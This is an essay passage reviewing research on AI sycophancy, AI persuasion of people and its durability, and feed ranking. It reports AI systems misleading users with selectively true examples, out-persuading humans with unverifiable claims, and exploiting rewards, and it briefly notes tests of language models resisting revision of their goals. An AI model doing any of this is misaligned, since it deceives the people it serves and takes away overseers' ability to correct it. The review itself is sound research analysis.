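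*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes how an AI can mislead people with true information. Participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with an AI's help. Suppose the rule allows any rising sequence and someone guesses that it allows only even numbers. An AI that picks examples to fit the guess will offer 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12. Both sequences follow the real rule, but neither reveals that the guess is wrong. With an ordinary GPT model, participants' confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first round and the third, though individual changes varied widely.

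All these effects follow a short interaction, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Every other day, most of them discussed personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while a control group used no AI. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51, against 5.70 in the neutral group.

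These differences are small, and the researchers had registered the measure of satisfaction as exploratory. People spent as much time with others as before, and their intellectual humility didn't change. But their views on whom to ask for advice did change, which matters because friends are among those who might correct what a flattering chatbot tells them. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a related four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which emotional dependence on a chatbot varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent.

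Two studies with seemingly conflicting results together suggest that people like a good deal of agreement but tire of it beyond some point. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and they felt it understood them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But the standard chatbot in that study was already about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models, so the study tested whether people wanted even more sycophancy. If people do tire of agreement beyond some point, training on user ratings would make models more sycophantic only up to that point, which may be lower for investment decisions than for broken friendships.

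### Persuasion and how long it lasts

Sycophancy mostly strengthens opinions people already hold. To change those opinions, a system would have to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current systems can do that. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

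| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After coaching against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

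The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was wrong.

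In the remaining experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the effect extends beyond survey answers, though a few pence of unexpected money is easy to give away.

The most useful result on lasting change came from a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, in which 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals.

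| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| humans | 7.3 | 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero |

About a seventh of the AI's effect persisted. That is a lot for one conversation of about 14 minutes, but very little compared with the fear that a chatbot can fundamentally change someone in an afternoon. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, the effect on a new decision to donate was no longer detectable. The shifts that *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports at 14 days might also fade.

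One conversation is also a poor model of a companion that someone talks to every day. If each conversation had a lasting effect of two points and the effects added up, ten conversations would move a person by 20 points. The total might equally be little more than two, because the later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the real consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI, but their experiments don't show which of these patterns is right.

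The researchers had also told the AI to persuade. The results show what a system can do when instructed, and they make it more plausible that an optimiser searching for ways to influence people would find some. They aren't evidence that any system has started persuading people because its training rewarded persuasion. The participants were paid volunteers, and an opinion about a policy is very different from what a person values most.

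### Ranked feeds and predictable users

Social media feeds have influenced far more people than chatbots have, and for much longer. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes and polarisation hardly changed.

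In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. This did shift participants' feelings towards that party, by about two points on a 100-point scale.

These results are compatible because the ten-day experiment targeted the posts most likely to arouse hostility, while the switch to a chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled out. Neither experiment can measure how ranking had already affected people who had used it for years. If a feed had slowly narrowed someone's interests, three months without it might not widen them again.

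Stuart Russell made a more specific claim in *Human Compatible*. He argued that a recommender that maximises clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable. Something close to this happened in Krueger and colleagues' news service, but the score there was predictive accuracy, so more predictable users raised it by definition. A recommender rewarded for clicks gains from a higher click rate, even if users become less predictable. If a user's chance of clicking an article rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, the recommender gets five times as many clicks, although that user's clicks are now as hard to predict as a coin toss. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the strong left-wing user did become easier to predict, but as a by-product of the higher click rate. Guessing "no click" is right 60 per cent of the time at the start, and guessing "click" is right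 75 per cent of the time at the limit.

So even in theory, Russell's claim holds for only some objectives. A platform could test it on real people by withholding ranking from a random group and checking after a year whether the same model predicted that group's clicks less accurately than other users' clicks. The feed experiments described here tracked attitudes and behaviour rather than predictability, so the claim remains open.

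### From incentive to lasting change

The best evidence from real people that influencing them earns an AI reward concerns flattery. People rate sycophantic replies higher and often choose to keep talking to the AI that wrote them, so training on their ratings will reward sycophancy, at least up to a point. For other kinds of influence, such as making someone easier to please over years, the reward exists in models and simulations, and researchers infer that it exists elsewhere.

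Experiments also show that systems can learn to exploit such rewards, but the clearest cases involve simulated users. The GPT-4o update is the best real-world candidate. It fits the theory closely, but the evidence is OpenAI's own account, and several changes were made together. The evidence that systems resist having their goals revised comes from the tests of language models that Hudson mentions.

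The evidence is thinnest on lasting changes in values. Persuasion by AI can still have a small, measurable effect on political opinions months later, and three weeks of using a sycophantic AI can slightly change whom people want to turn to for advice. In both cases, though, researchers had told the AI how to behave. None of the studies described here trained a system on real people's feedback, let it discover influence by itself, and then checked a year later whether those people wanted different things. Williams and colleagues decided against even the training part, because of the cost and because it might have taught a chatbot to exploit real people in distress.
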